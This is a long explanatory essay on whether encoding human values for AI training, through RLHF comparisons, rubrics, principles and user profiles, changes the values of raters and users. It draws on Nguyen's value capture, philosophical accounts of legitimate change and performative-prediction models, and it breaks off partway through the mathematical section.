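# Whether specifying human values for AI changes those values

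## What it means to make human values readable by a machine

Value alignment is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to make AI systems act according to human values. A value here is something a person cares about and judges conduct by, like honesty or kindness. Software has no direct access to values, so developers turn them into material that a program can process (choices between pairs of answers, ratings, written principles, profiles of individual users) and train the system on it.

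Most criticism of the procedure concerns whether the material accurately captures what people value. Less attention goes to the possibility that answering the questions, reading the results or living with the resulting systems could change what people care about. A reflexive effect is a change in people's values caused by measuring those values, encoding them or optimising a system for them. Such an effect would matter for alignment because a system could end up matching people's values partly by changing them.

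### Following kindness into a reward model

The best-known procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare answers from a language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements as a numerical score, then train the language model to produce answers that score well. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, credits RLHF with the success of ChatGPT and treats it as one of several training stages today.

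Suppose the value is kindness in giving advice. Lambert illustrates style with two replies to a user who is panicking about a presentation tomorrow. The first says that the user will be fine and should practise a few times, get some sleep and stop overthinking. The second says that this sounds stressful, suggests one practice run and one or two main points, and tells the user it is fine to rest. Many people would call the second reply kinder because it is warmer, but some would rather hear the blunt one from a friend because it treats the problem as small.

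Before raters compare two outputs, someone has to tell them what to look for. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) includes some of the instructions behind InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. The excerpt, from the final evaluations, lists three criteria for outputs: they should be helpful, truthful and harmless. Kindness appears under "harmless", on the same line as respect, consideration and not denigrating groups. When collecting the training data, the researchers had raters put helpfulness above the other two criteria. So kindness has already been narrowed to something like an absence of nastiness, which raters weigh against helpfulness.

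The word "kind" also loses some of its meaning when it is replaced by "better than the other one". Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, explains that philosophers distinguish thick concepts such as "cruel" or "honest", which both describe and judge conduct, from thin ones such as "good" and "bad", which do little except judge. "Kind" is thick, so someone who calls a piece of advice kind can usually say what makes it so, and the comparison leaves out that description.

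The InstructGPT raters were about forty contractors, whom the company chose partly for their agreement with its own researchers. Most of the prompts they judged for the reward model came from customers, whose intentions they had to guess. A rater looking at the panicking user cannot know whether the talk is a class exercise or a job interview, and the kind response might be different in each case. Raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, which Ouyang and colleagues considered high for so complex a task, but two raters still disagreed on more than a quarter of the comparisons.

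Each rater ranked between four and nine outputs for a prompt, and software split the ranking into pairs, six for four outputs and thirty-six for nine. Each pair records which output the rater preferred, but not why, and usually not how strongly. For example, Lambert mentions an early Anthropic project that collected judgements on an eight-point scale and then reduced them to a binary signal for training.

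The reward model turns these wins and losses into scores by way of the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for paired contests. If reply A has score rA and reply B has score rB, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Suppose that partway through training the warm reply scores 1.2 and the blunt one 0.4. The gap is 0.8, so the predicted chance that a rater picks the warm reply is 1/(1 + exp(−0.8)), or about 69%. The error is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the rater's actual choice, which is 0.37 if the next rater picks the warm reply and 1.17 if they pick the blunt one. Training then raises the chosen reply's score and lowers the other's, and the adjustment is larger when the model gave the choice a lower probability.

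The formula uses only the gap between the two scores. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 give the same 69%, so the comparison cannot show whether both replies are kind or both are cruel. The formula also gives the same result for very different groups of people. If raters choose the warm reply 70 times out of 100, the best-fitting gap is ln(70/30), about 0.85. That gap would result from seventy people who are sure that kindness means warmth and thirty who are sure that it means frankness, from a hundred people who lean slightly towards warmth and each pick it seven times in ten, or from forty people who firmly prefer warmth and sixty who have no view and toss a coin.

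In the last step, the developers use the reward model's scores to train the language model. The program draws a prompt, generates a reply, scores it with the reward model and adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring replies more likely. Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a penalty that grows as the new model's outputs drift from the starting model's, because heavy training against a reward model makes its scores unreliable. No rater takes part at this stage, and the language model learns to write text that raters would probably have preferred. If a user writes about a bereavement, the score for the reply is extrapolated from comparisons that may have had nothing to do with grief.

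### Other forms of the same thing

Unlike pairwise comparisons, ratings show whether a rater thought a reply was good or poor in itself, although one person's two out of five may be another's three. Rubrics break the judgement into items, such as "acknowledges the user's distress", which a grader (often another AI model) checks one at a time. They preserve reasons, but only those that the rubric's author thought of. Written principles, as in Anthropic's "constitutional AI", can use the word "kind" but leave its interpretation to the model that applies them. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), a position paper, argues that preference orderings and unstructured text both struggle to distinguish values from other signals.

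A system can infer a user's profile without asking them anything, using stored conversations or traces of the kind Lambert lists, such as time spent on a page, a closed tab, or a repeated question. The profile captures what people do unprompted, but it offers no good way to separate what they want from what they are used to. Each of these forms gives an institution a standard format for recording and comparing people, which scholars of government call legibility.

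Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 value-alignment papers to see how much thought the field has given to the values it is encoding. They started from four highly cited works, gathered 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them, discarded those that mention value alignment only in passing, and had two team members score each remaining paper. By their count, 79% of the papers neither define nor describe values, 82% use preferences as a stand-in for them, and 90% treat values as measurable. Nine in ten do not say whose values they mean.

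The sample leans towards preferences because its four starting points include the founding papers of RLHF, so the audit is better evidence about that tradition than about alignment research in general. The scoring was also unreliable in places. Annotators agreed 75% of the time on whether a paper defines value, with a kappa of 0.22 (kappa corrects agreement for chance; 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect), though kappa tends to be low when most answers are the same. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review of 172 papers, supports the main finding, as it also found that definitions were often shallow where there were any.

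Smart and colleagues report that 53% of the papers treat values as static. This figure is the most relevant to the reflexive effect, but it deserves little trust because annotators agreed only 51% of the time on that question. The assumption is easier to see in the method, since a reward model fitted once to a fixed set of comparisons cannot account for a rater who later changes her mind. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object to this assumption on philosophical grounds. They argue that people construct preferences out of reasons and values, so preferences shift with context and over time, and it becomes unclear what being aligned with someone means once their preferences have shifted.

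### How the values might move

One way specifying values can change them is by affecting the people who answer the questions. A contractor who spends weeks choosing between warm and blunt advice may end up with a firmer idea of kindness than she started with, or a different one.

Unlike the contractor who only clicks on replies, some people read the encoded values themselves. A user might read on a settings page that she "prefers gentle feedback" and take this as a fact about herself, or she might read a company's published principles and adopt them as a standard.

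The remaining route is through using AI. Someone who takes advice for years from a chatbot that developers have tuned towards warm replies might come to hear frankness as rudeness, even if they have never rated a reply. This route reaches far more people than the other two, and it can also influence those routes. Lambert notes that popular applications now collect comparisons from users during ordinary conversations. A chatbot may therefore shape the sense of kindness of people who later supply the data for its successor.

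A reflexive effect, in which people's values change to match a measure, is easily confused with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Suppose raters like replies that open with sympathy. Training on their scores could produce a chatbot that opens every reply with sympathy, even when someone only wants a train time. Its score would rise without it becoming any kinder. If only Goodhart's law is at work, users still know what kindness is, so they find the chatbot cloying, and their complaints give developers something to correct. In a reflexive effect, users come to think that kindness consists of an opening line of sympathy, and they stop complaining. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's "value capture", in which a simplified outside version of a value takes over someone's reasoning, is a reflexive effect.

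Goodhart failures and reflexive effects require different evidence to detect. A developer can catch a Goodhart failure by asking people whether the high-scoring replies are any good. That question won't reveal a reflexive effect, because people whose values have shifted to match the specification will say the replies are good. The penalty in the training formula won't reveal it either, because it compares one version of the language model with another and contains no term for the person.

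### Telling a changed value from its lookalikes

A rater might pick the blunt reply in January and the warm one in March. The switch could be noise, if she had no firm view and might have clicked either way both times. She could be expressing the same values differently because the interface now asks which reply is "more supportive". Perhaps she had never considered how to advise a panicking stranger and formed a preference while answering. Or perhaps she used to believe that kindness meant frankness and no longer does. A value has changed only in the last case, but the data are the same two clicks in all four.

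Noise alone could make people's values appear to change considerably. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of replies twice, three days apart. They chose the same side again 73.9% of the time when they had first called one reply much better, but only 58.6% of the time when they had called it slightly better, so about four in ten slight preferences had reversed or disappeared.

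Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found a rater who gave the same exchange of greetings scores of 10, 50 and 100 on a hundred-point scale. They call this a non-attitude, an answer from someone who has no opinion. Another rater gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. A rater could have an opinion here, and the researchers infer that this one formed it while answering, seeing the reply as balanced the first time and evasive the second. That would be a constructed preference, as opposed to one retrieved from memory. They sorted 44 such cases and classed 57% as non-attitudes and 32% as constructed preferences. But they had selected only cases where the scores differed by at least 15 points, and they classified them largely by content, so these shares do not show how common either is among ratings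 in general.

Noise also doesn't necessarily cancel out. In a second dataset, where people rated how harmful various requests were, the less consistent raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average, and removing the most inconsistent ones reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The difference in scores may be partly arithmetic, because a rater who puts nearly everything at the top of the scale has little room to be inconsistent. Even so, a developer who changes the mix of raters could see the measured values shift even though nobody's values have changed.

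The clearest case of altered expression comes from Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. They taught participants the scoring rule of a small delivery game (lose a point per move, gain one per coin and fifty for reaching the goal) and asked them to compare pairs of routes. Some participants, chosen at random, also saw each route's points total, and others saw how far the route fell short of the best available play. Each display shifted choices towards the quantity shown, with around forty people in each group. In a smaller experiment, with nine people per group, asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" instead of which path they preferred also shifted answers slightly. The scoring rule stayed the same throughout, but people appplied it differently when choosing between routes. Reactivity, a change in behaviour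 because people know someone is measuring them, can likewise change their answers without changing what they count as good.

Researchers can help separate these explanations by checking whether the difference persists after the measuring ends, whether it carries over to other settings, and whether it is absent in comparable people who were not measured.

| Explanation | After measurement ends | In other settings | Compared with unmeasured people |
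|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | No lasting direction | No pattern | Same on average |
| Altered expression | Fades with the question or display | Mostly where similar questions come up | Different answers, same conduct |
| Newly formed preference | May last or fade | Close to the matter in question | A view where others have none |
| Altered value | Lasts | Shows in conduct and in the reasons people give | A departure from a view both groups once held |

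No single test is enough to show that people's values have changed. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained ten people to compare routes by their points totals, then moved them to a different game with spaceships and a new scoring rule. The participants kept comparing by points totals, but this shows only that a way of answering comparison questions transferred. A convincing test would look at behaviour outside the questionnaire, such as the advice that former raters give their friends. Li's discussion of the attitude-behaviour gap, the old finding that what people say they prefer often differs from what they do, also supports looking beyond questionnaires.

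Telling a new preference from an altered value is harder still, because a researcher must know what the person thought beforehand, and asking her could change her view. If researchers randomly assign one group to compare replies for a month and another to do unrelated work, a lasting difference in how the two groups treat people must come from the comparing, but it will not show whether the raters gave up an old view or formed their first one. To find that out, researchers need earlier evidence that was not collected for the study, such as old messages.

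By these tests, the evidence from rating data is limited. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that alignment aims at a target "partially formed by the asking". Their examples make it plausible that many preferences do not exist until people are asked about them. But most of their data come from existing sets of ratings with no unmeasured comparison group, and cannot show that anyone left the task with different values.

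None of the tests shows whether a change is welcome. One rater might grow gentler, notice it and be glad, while another might miss a frankness she used to value. Both have changed, and their approval or regret is a judgment about whether the change was good. Even approval is questionable evidence that it was, because the rater now judges kindness by the new standard.

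## Philosophical arguments about simplified values and legitimate change

C. Thi Nguyen has made the most detailed case that people lose something when they adopt a simplified version of a value. Suppose a rater comes to think of kindness as mostly a matter of warmth, and likes the idea. How far his argument applies to her depends on what raters see and do. Philosophers who write about choices that change the chooser have given more attention than Nguyen to whether her liking the idea shows that she has lost nothing.

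### Value capture

*Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) begins with a relative's holiday in Europe. Her friends John and Shelley wore Fitbits, wristbands that count steps. They refused to go to the opera because it involved too little walking, and cancelled dinners when they were short of the day's target. Nguyen guesses that they never decided steps mattered more than art or friendship. The step count was clear and always available, and no device measured art or friendship.

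He calls this value capture and gives three conditions for it. A person has values that are rich, subtle or still forming. Their surroundings present an explicit version of one of those values, usually simplified, standardised or turned into a number. That version, unmodified, then comes to dominate their reasoning in the relevant part of life. Value capture can also happen to groups, such as the governments that tried to improve their ranking in the United Nations' Human Development Index although no reward depended on it.

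The first condition includes values that are still forming, so the definition covers newly formed preferences as well as altered values. Nguyen does not need to distinguish them, because in either case the person ends up with a ready-made value.

Nguyen distinguishes two kinds of capture. In wholesale capture, people describe their values differently from before, like someone who took up a career for the joy of it and now cares only about the money. In application capture, the description stays the same but the criteria for applying it change. Nguyen imagines an academic who would say throughout his career that he cares about truth and understanding, but who has come to judge his articles by their citations and the rank of the journal, and to write more of the kind that score well. Nguyen suspects that application capture is just as common. It is also harder to detect, because asking people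 to describe their values would not reveal it. A rater could say before and after a year's work that kindness means paying attention to the person, even though she now looks only for a sympathetic first sentence in a reply.

A person can use a simple target without being captured by it. Nguyen describes wanting a kind of health he finds hard to put into words, which involves moving easily and no longer feeling clumsy and broken after too long at a laptop. That goal is too vague to guide him from day to day, so he might count steps instead. After a few months he would ask whether he was happier and whether his body worked better, and then keep the target, drop it or add others. Used this way, the step count is a proxy under reflective control. Someone captured by the target would never do this review, or would judge the results by the number of steps.

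During those first few months, though, the two walkers behave identically. Nguyen has heard many people say that they put on a Fitbit for health or happiness and found years later that they had forgotten the larger goal, so one condition can turn into the other with no event to mark the change. Also, if "unmodified" is read literally, someone who lowers her target from ten thousand steps to eight thousand would not count as captured, though her life may look much like Shelley's. It seems better to treat capture as a matter of degree, which depends on how often people revisit a target and what they consult when they do.

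### Why values should fit the person

Nguyen does not think capture is always wrong. He compares it to outsourcing, which is quick and convenient and gives up some control over the product. His argument about what people give up can be put in four steps:

1. People do better when the specific values they live by suit their temperament, culture and circumstances.
2. They arrive at such values by trying some out and adjusting them to how life then goes.
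3. Institutions design metrics around their own need for information that travels and adds up, and individuals cannot adjust those metrics.
4. A captured person takes on such a metric as it stands, and so stops adjusting.

Captured people will therefore tend to live by values that suit them less well than others they could have had.

The idea of trying values out comes from the philosopher Elijah Millgram's book *Practical Induction* (1997). Millgram denies that people deduce their working aims, such as a runner's wish for a better marathon time, from a general idea of the good. He thinks they take up the aims that come with a job or hobby and see what living by them is like. Interest and absorption are evidence that an aim suits them, and boredom is evidence against it. Nguyen's own example is rock climbing. He began by trying to move up the standard scale of difficulty, and he was miserable.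 When he instead looked for elegant climbs and tried to do them delicately, he came home restored. In an interview quoted in Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy*, he says he also spent years writing papers that bored him in order to rise in the profession's rankings, and the boredom eventually made him ask what he was doing.

Groups can learn in the same way. Improvising comedians have learned to accept every suggestion and build on it. This works on stage but would work badly in analytic philosophy, where people make progress by attacking each other's arguments.

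However, capture can itself produce the good feelings that Millgram treats as evidence of fit. Nguyen explains that people find metrics attractive because a clear goal is pleasant to have. It spares them the work of weighing one thing against another, and other people understand it immediately. He adds that a captured person can be wholehearted and energetic, which by Millgram's standard gives her good reason to think the metric suits her. Nguyen's most persuasive cases involve people who override bad feedback, such as walkers who keep going despite painful knees. His argument applies much less easily to someone who enjoys both the score and the activity.

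The claim about institutions rests on the historian Theodore Porter's work on why administrators like numbers. A teacher's written comments can focus on clarity for one student and originality for the next, and Nguyen would give a future nurse different advice from a future lawyer. But such comments mean little to someone who does not know the course, and nobody can average them. A grade is easy to share and compare because it leaves out this detail. Nguyen therefore doubts that better metrics would solve the problem, since the features that make a grade useful to a registrar make it a poor standard for a student to live by. In *C. Thi Nguyen on Why Measuring Everything Ruins Everything*, a conversation with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, he applies the point to body mass index. Health officials can tell from a sudden five-point jump across a whole country that something has happened,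 but BMI is a terrible goal for one person's life.

Mounk replies that critics too often compare metrics with perfection instead of with whatever would replace them. American university entrance tests are somewhat discriminatory, he says, but less so than personal statements, which wealthy parents can improve by paying for tutors and volunteering trips. He also points out that people who do without a metric tend to reinvent one. Letters of recommendation for graduate school are long and descriptive, but what counts is often whether the last line recommends the student "strongly" or "enthusiastically", which works like a score out of five. This is a good argument against abolishing metrics, but Nguyen objects to people adopting them as personal values, so he can accept nearly all of Mounk's argument.

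Another objection is that everyone gets their values from somewhere else. Nguyen agrees. A friend taught him to love jazz by showing him the thrill of live improvisation, and he suspects she would have been disappointed if ten years later he had valued exactly the same things in it as she did. Parents and religions likewise supply a starting point that people adapt. This answers the charge of romantic individualism, but it doesn't account well for people who want a rule because it is not theirs to alter. A monk may feel that changing his order's rule to suit his temperament would defeat the purpose of having one. Nguyen could reply that generations of monks have already adjusted the rule by living under it, while no step counter has been adjusted that way. But that reply would make the quality of the standard the problem, and adopting a standard unmodified could then be harmless.

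People also choose capture, often with some idea of what it involves. They buy a Fitbit or join the language app Duolingo because points will get them to do what they already wanted to do. Seen this way, capture gives them more control over their lives. Nguyen once argued that capture violates autonomy, but he dropped that argument after reading feminist philosophers on how much even autonomous people depend on others for their values. He remains undecided on the question. In his published argument, consent makes no difference to whether capture is harmful. He compares adopting a metric to clicking "accept" on a software licence, where the user agrees, but only to the whole package, and any harm comes from what the package contains.

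This retreat makes it a factual question whether capture usually leaves people worse off, because if the harm consists in a poor fit, a person whose borrowed metric happens to suit her has not been harmed. Nguyen draws on a good deal of sociology and history to show that capture happens, but he relies mainly on Millgram, his own climbing and some well-chosen illustrations to show that it makes lives worse.

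The strongest counterargument may be that shared standards let people act together. Nguyen tells a lightly fictionalised story about humanities departments at his university campaigning against budget cuts. He wanted to push for creative work and a variety of intellectual interests. The group settled on 5% more posts and a 20% rise in the representation of people of colour, because administrators could understand those targets and the group could track them for years even as its representatives changed. Nguyen uses the term "value swamping" for cases where targets that people helped to set come to dominate their reasoning. In this story, the targets lose detail because the project is so large, and people's participation in setting them does not restore it.

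He accepts that tradeoff for cutting carbon emissions or raising vaccination rates, but sees much less reason to accept it for a common standard of fitness or family life. He proposes a "value federalism" in which people pursue some values across a whole society and settle others locally or alone. The distinction matters for proposals to let the public write an AI system's principles, because even citizens who drafted every line themselves would still have to leave out whatever strangers would not understand.

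### What *The Score* adds, and what reviewers made of it

Nguyen's book *The Score* (2026) presents the argument to general readers. In a very favourable review, *How to be less box-shaped*, MacIver (2026) estimates that about 80% of the book will be familiar to people who know Nguyen's earlier work. The main addition is the puzzle of why scores, which make games enjoyable, seem to drain the life out of school and work.

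Games differ from metrics partly because players take on a game's values only temporarily. *A Philosopher's Case for Living Playfully Without Keeping Score* (Rothfeld, 2026) summarises the difference by saying that games let people try values on, while metrics impose values and present them as the right ones. Someone playing charades tries hard to win, but the purpose is to be silly with friends, and losing does not spoil the evening. Games are also easier to leave. In 99% Invisible's *The Score*, a podcast episode about the book, Nguyen observes that a person who quits a game loses nothing, whereas an employee who ignores her performance targets loses her job. He recommends keeping an ironic distance from metrics, for example by caring about subscriber numbers only as far as they help one to communicate. He now lets the students in one of his classes design their own grading system.

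The book is also firmer about how scores affect groups. In *Score-Keeping and Convergence*, Henderson calls this passage one of the book's most important: "Scoring systems don't just discover a convergence that was already there. They produce convergence." Nguyen suggests, for instance, that wine scores have favoured bold, fruity wines over subtler ones that may go better with food.

In *Is Life a Game?*, his *New Yorker* review of the book, Joshua Rothman doubts that life in general is becoming more uniform. He agrees that people rate and rank nearly everything, but argues that they also have more niches to choose from than ever, and that each niche develops its own standards as it grows. He finds Nguyen's closing advice, to follow whatever one finds meaningful without having to justify it to others, "strikingly atomized, individualistic" for a book about something as sociable as games.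 The niches are a real problem for the claim about convergence, but less of a problem for the argument about fit, because a yo-yo forum's idea of a good trick can capture someone's values as thoroughly as a university ranking can.

Martin (2026), in *Book Review*, objects to comparing metrics with games. He argues that a game's scoring system is part of the game, whereas people apply metrics to ordinary activities after the fact. A list of national incomes, for example, becomes a contest only when someone treats it as one. Martin thinks Nguyen defines scoring systems too broadly, and that people can sometimes escape capture by noticing that no game is going on. He also disputes Nguyen's favourite example of a healthy ranking, the website BoardGameGeek, whose serious users, according to Nguyen, pay little attention to its overall scores. Martin says that publishers advertise those scores prominently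 and that he has received many messages from users who care about them. His main objection makes capture depend on how people regard a number, so it is harder to extend Nguyen's argument to numbers people never see.

### Whether the argument covers reward models

John and Shelley could see their scores on their wrists, but raters seldom see a score for their own values, and most people who use a chatbot never encounter its reward model. The University of Utah, where Nguyen teaches, connects his book to machine learning through the data, saying that a program trained to predict student success from graduation rates will overlook curiosity because those rates don't measure it. This problem comes from narrow measurement and would exist even if no student's values changed.

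A rater sees instructions, which she cannot change, that briefly explain what makes one reply better than another. If the company selects raters partly for agreeing with its own researchers, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, she also has a reason to learn what those researchers prefer. The instructions are therefore an explicit, simplified standard from outside, written to get consistent results from many workers, much like the standards Nguyen describes. They probably influence her less than a Fitbit influences its wearer, since she has no personal total that rises as she works, and she may follow them without taking them seriously and forget them after work. The argument doesn't show that the standard would come to dominate how she treats her friends.

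However, rating is worse than wearing a Fitbit in one respect, because the rater doesn't live with the results. A walker can feel her knees hurt, but a rater never learns whether the panicking speaker slept better after the warm reply or gave a good talk after the blunt one. She may apply a standard of kindness thousands of times without the experience that Millgram relies on to correct people's values. If the work does change her, application capture seems the most likely form, with the standard becoming a habit of noticing some things and overlooking others.

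Reading the encoded values comes closest to Nguyen's examples. A user who finds "prefers gentle feedback" on a settings page is reading an explicit, simplified statement that seems authoritative because it appears to come from data. The claim that she cannot adjust it may not hold, because some settings pages allow corrections. The statement is also based on her own behaviour, unlike a law school ranking, which applies one formula to every school. She is therefore less at risk of adopting a standard value than of mistaking her past habits for her character. When a published principle tells a model to be kind, readers can interpret "kind" for themselves, which they cannot do with a step count.

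Nguyen's second condition fails for people who simply use the system, because they see thousands of warm replies but no statement that kindness amounts to warmth. They absorb any values they absorb the way children pick up manners, which Nguyen thinks can be a perfectly good beginning. Users can also tailor the system to some extent by asking for blunter answers. Some of the argument still applies, however. Like the humanities campaign, developers who train one reward model for millions of people are under pressure to keep what holds across contexts and drop the rest. And while John could have taken off his Fitbit for a week to see what he missed, a user who does not know that a proxy exists has little chance of keeping it under reflective control.

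A reward model combines the judgments of raters who disagree into one pair of scores, but raters in the minority may not change their views. Nguyen's examples, courts and rankings, make people's views converge because the verdicts are public and people act on them. A reward model's scores are hidden, so they could have this effect only through the replies they produce, and only studies of users can show whether they do.

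### Which changes are legitimate

*AI models inherently alter "human values"*, a forum post on value drift, makes a much stronger claim than Nguyen does. It argues that every restatement of human values changes them, whether a person or a machine does the restating, and that even an aligned model does this. It gives the example of Gail, a casual fan of archery whose video recommendations lead to a local club and a tournament. A system that stuck to Gail's original interests would now be useless, and one that kept up would have helped to change them. The post adds that there is no standard outside all human norms by which to judge such changes bad.

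If the first part is right, then the fact that the system changed her is not in itself grounds for complaint. The second part is less decisive than it seems, because people distinguish teaching from brainwashing every day without any such external standard. They do need some account of the difference, and a difficult case helps test the available accounts.

Suppose a rater starts with a complicated view of kindness in advice. She thinks it depends on who is asking and what is at stake, and that the kind thing is sometimes to tease, ask a question, or say nothing. After several thousand comparisons, she thinks that kind advice acknowledges the other person's feelings before anything else, and that the rest of her earlier view was confused. She now advises her friends this way. Nobody lied to her or forced her to change her mind, and she is glad that she changed it.

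#### Her gladness as evidence

The philosopher L. A. Paul, in *Transformative Experience* (2014), gives a reason to be careful with that gladness. Some experiences teach people things they could not have learned otherwise and also change what they care about. In Paul's best-known example, someone is deciding whether to become a vampire, and all her friends who have become vampires say they love it. Their enthusiasm is little help to her, because the change may have altered what they value. The rater's approval of her simpler view has the same weakness, since a job that had pushed her towards bluntness might have left her equally pleased.

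Paul suggests that people facing such a choice can ask whether they want to discover who they would become. The rater never faced that choice, because she signed up for paid work and changed gradually. So Paul's account undermines one argument in favour of the change but does not show that the change was bad.

In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Richard Pettigrew treats a person's past, present and future selves rather like members of a group. He gives each self's values a weight and recommends the option with the highest weighted total. Suppose the rater's earlier self would score the complicated view 8 and the simple one 3, while her later self would score them 5 and 9. With equal weights, the complicated view wins by 6.5 to 6. If the later self gets 60% of the weight, the simple view wins by 6.6 to 6.2.

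The verdict therefore depends on the weights and on the assumption that an 8 means the same thing to both selves. Pettigrew devotes much of the book to these difficulties. His approach at least stops the later self from deciding alone. But it is a theory of rational choice that takes each self's values as given, so the result would be the same even if the rater's employer had changed her values by hypnosis.

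#### Conditions for an AI system

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that preferences come in layers, from passing wants through practical goals and identity to abstract values, and that interacting with an AI system helps form them. On this view, a system can't avoid all influence on preferences, so they propose limiting that influence with conditions a system could in principle be built to meet. The system should try to improve people's well-being only in ways that satisfy five "meta-preferences", most of which they write as constraints on the whole course of an interaction.

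Inner coherence requires the layers of a person's values to support one another. A measure of disagreement between them, added up over time, must stay below a set tolerance. The rater passes easily because her wants, goals and principles now all recommend the sympathetic opening, whereas her old view often left her torn. This is worrying because any simplification of someone's values is likely to reduce this disagreement. Nguyen observes that captured people are simplified rather than divided against themselves.

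The test for reflective endorsement is whether the person, at the end of the period, would wish that things had gone differently. The rater would not, so she passes this test too, as would Paul's vampires. Kanwal and Tran use the final state for simplicity and mention alternatives, such as requiring endorsement over a span of time. A longer span would identify people who come to regret the change, but not those who have lost the point of view from which they might regret it.

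Bounded influence depends on nobody's approval. It compares the person's expected preferences under the system with those she would have had under some baseline, and limits both the gap at any moment and the total:

Σ gap(t) ≤ B, and gap(t) ≤ δ at every time t

Suppose a number from 0 to 1 measures how far the rater equates kindness with warmth. Without the job, she would have stayed at 0.50. Over four months of rating she moves to 0.55, 0.60, 0.65 and 0.70, so the gaps are 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20, which total 0.50. If B is 0.60 and δ is 0.25, the job is within its limits. If she stays at 0.70 for a fifth month, the total rises to 0.70 and exceeds B, although she has not changed any further. Under this rule, any lasting change eventually pushes the total past B, even one that everybody would call an improvement.

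Kanwal and Tran describe the limit on individual gaps as a limit on speed, but the formula restricts how far the person is from the baseline, not how fast she got there. It would allow a jump of 0.24 in one afternoon. Using expected preferences also hides some changes. If the job were equally likely to move her to 0.70 or to 0.30, the average would remain at 0.50 and the measured influence would be zero. A later version could fix these faults in a first sketch, but choosing the baseline is harder. Kanwal and Tran suggest that it might be minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in education. They concede that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate where a person's existing course already reflects discrimination or addiction.

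The condition they call epistemic integrity forbids a system from making people more mistaken about facts that shape their preferences. It would count against the rater's change if she had come to believe, wrongly, that anxious people always cope better after sympathy. It does not apply if she has the facts right and just cares more about warmth, because it is meant to exclude moral disagreement.

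Under the remaining condition, empowerment under uncertainty, a system that is unsure what someone wants should favour actions that keep her options open. Kanwal and Tran count her ability to keep revising her beliefs and preferences as one of those options, so this condition is the most sensitive to what the rater may have lost. It is also the only one of the five without a formula. Kanwal and Tran say that the list is one possible set, and that how to define the layers, measure the distances and set the tolerances are open questions. The proposal is currently more useful for identifying what developers would have to measure than for deciding which changes to allow.

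#### How the change came about

Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) shifts attention from the rater's present attitude to its causes. In the fable, a fox who cannot reach some grapes decides they are sour. Elster calls such preferences adaptive because people's wants shrink to fit what is available, through a process they neither choose nor notice. He contrasts this with character planning, in which someone deliberately tries to want less, as a Stoic might.

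The rater's case fits this uncomfortably well. Her screen let her choose reply A or reply B, but not ask the speaker a question first or say that the answer depends on the person. The parts of her old view that she now calls muddle are the ones she could not express in the task. Elster also supplies a test. An adaptive preference tends to reverse when the missing options come back, while one that rests on learning should survive. Her employer could let her write advice in her own words for a few months and see whether the questions and the teasing return. The result would need careful interpretation, because a preference might persist as much from habit as from insight, and a rater who changes back may just be adapting to the new task. Still, this evidence does not depend on how she feels about her present view.

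The AI safety researcher Nora Ammann, in a series of essays called *The Value Change Problem* (2023), also judges legitimacy by the process of change. In her view, a change of values is more legitimate the more the person takes part in directing it and remains able to notice where it is going and correct it. Nguyen similarly insists on continual adjustment, but he values it because it produces values that fit the person better, whereas Ammann could object to a change even if it happened to suit the person perfectly.

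By her standard, the rater's story is incomplete. If the rater argued over difficult pairs with colleagues, tried the simple rule on her friends and kept it because it helped them, then she simplified her view much as an experienced doctor might, and her gladness reflects something she learned. If she picked up the rule without noticing while trying to match the expected answers, she had very little part in the change. To tell which had happened, a developer would need a record of her reasons from the months in between.

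Taking part also requires some power over the terms. A rater whose next contract depends on agreeing with the majority cannot safely experiment with her standards at work. Users need such power too, even when a system is meant to serve their own ideals. In *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors*, Lang (2025) defends AI advisers designed around what a person aspires to become. Queloz objects that someone could use such advisers to manipulate people "under conditions of unequal power". Lang replies that his blueprint, if followed, should rule out interference by third parties. But an adviser built around a user's aspirations would be well placed to influence what she hopes for next, and she would have to trust that the company running it had followed the blueprint.

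## Mathematical models in which the measured values move

When an adviser learns what a user hopes for and also influences those hopes, each keeps responding to the other, which makes the process hard to reason about in words. Several groups of researchers have modeled this kind of loop with equations, which let them work out where the process ends, whether anyone monitoring it would notice, and which quantities determine how much people's values change. The equations cannot establish that real people's values change at all, because the researchers choose how the modeled people respond.

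### Predictions that change what they predict

A bank that expects an applicant to default charges her a higher interest rate, and the higher rate makes her more likely to default. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) use this example to introduce predictions that change the population they describe. They also mention recommendations, which shape what people like and therefore what they consume.

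Ordinary machine learning treats the data as fixed and looks for the model with the smallest error. Perdomo and colleagues replace the fixed data with a distribution map, D(θ). Here θ stands for a model's settings, and D(θ) for the data a developer would collect after putting that model to use. The error that matters is then

PR(θ) = average loss of model θ on data drawn from D(θ)

They call this the performative risk. It is harder to minimise than an ordinary error because changing θ changes both the predictions and the people being predicted.

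Developers usually deal with shifting data by retraining: they deploy a model, collect new data and fit the model again. If retraining converges, it reaches a stable point, a model that best fits the data its own deployment produces. An optimal point is a model with the lowest performative risk. Perdomo and colleagues use the example of a biased coin to show that stable and optimal points can differ. The coin flip can represent a user's choice between a warm reply and a blunt one.

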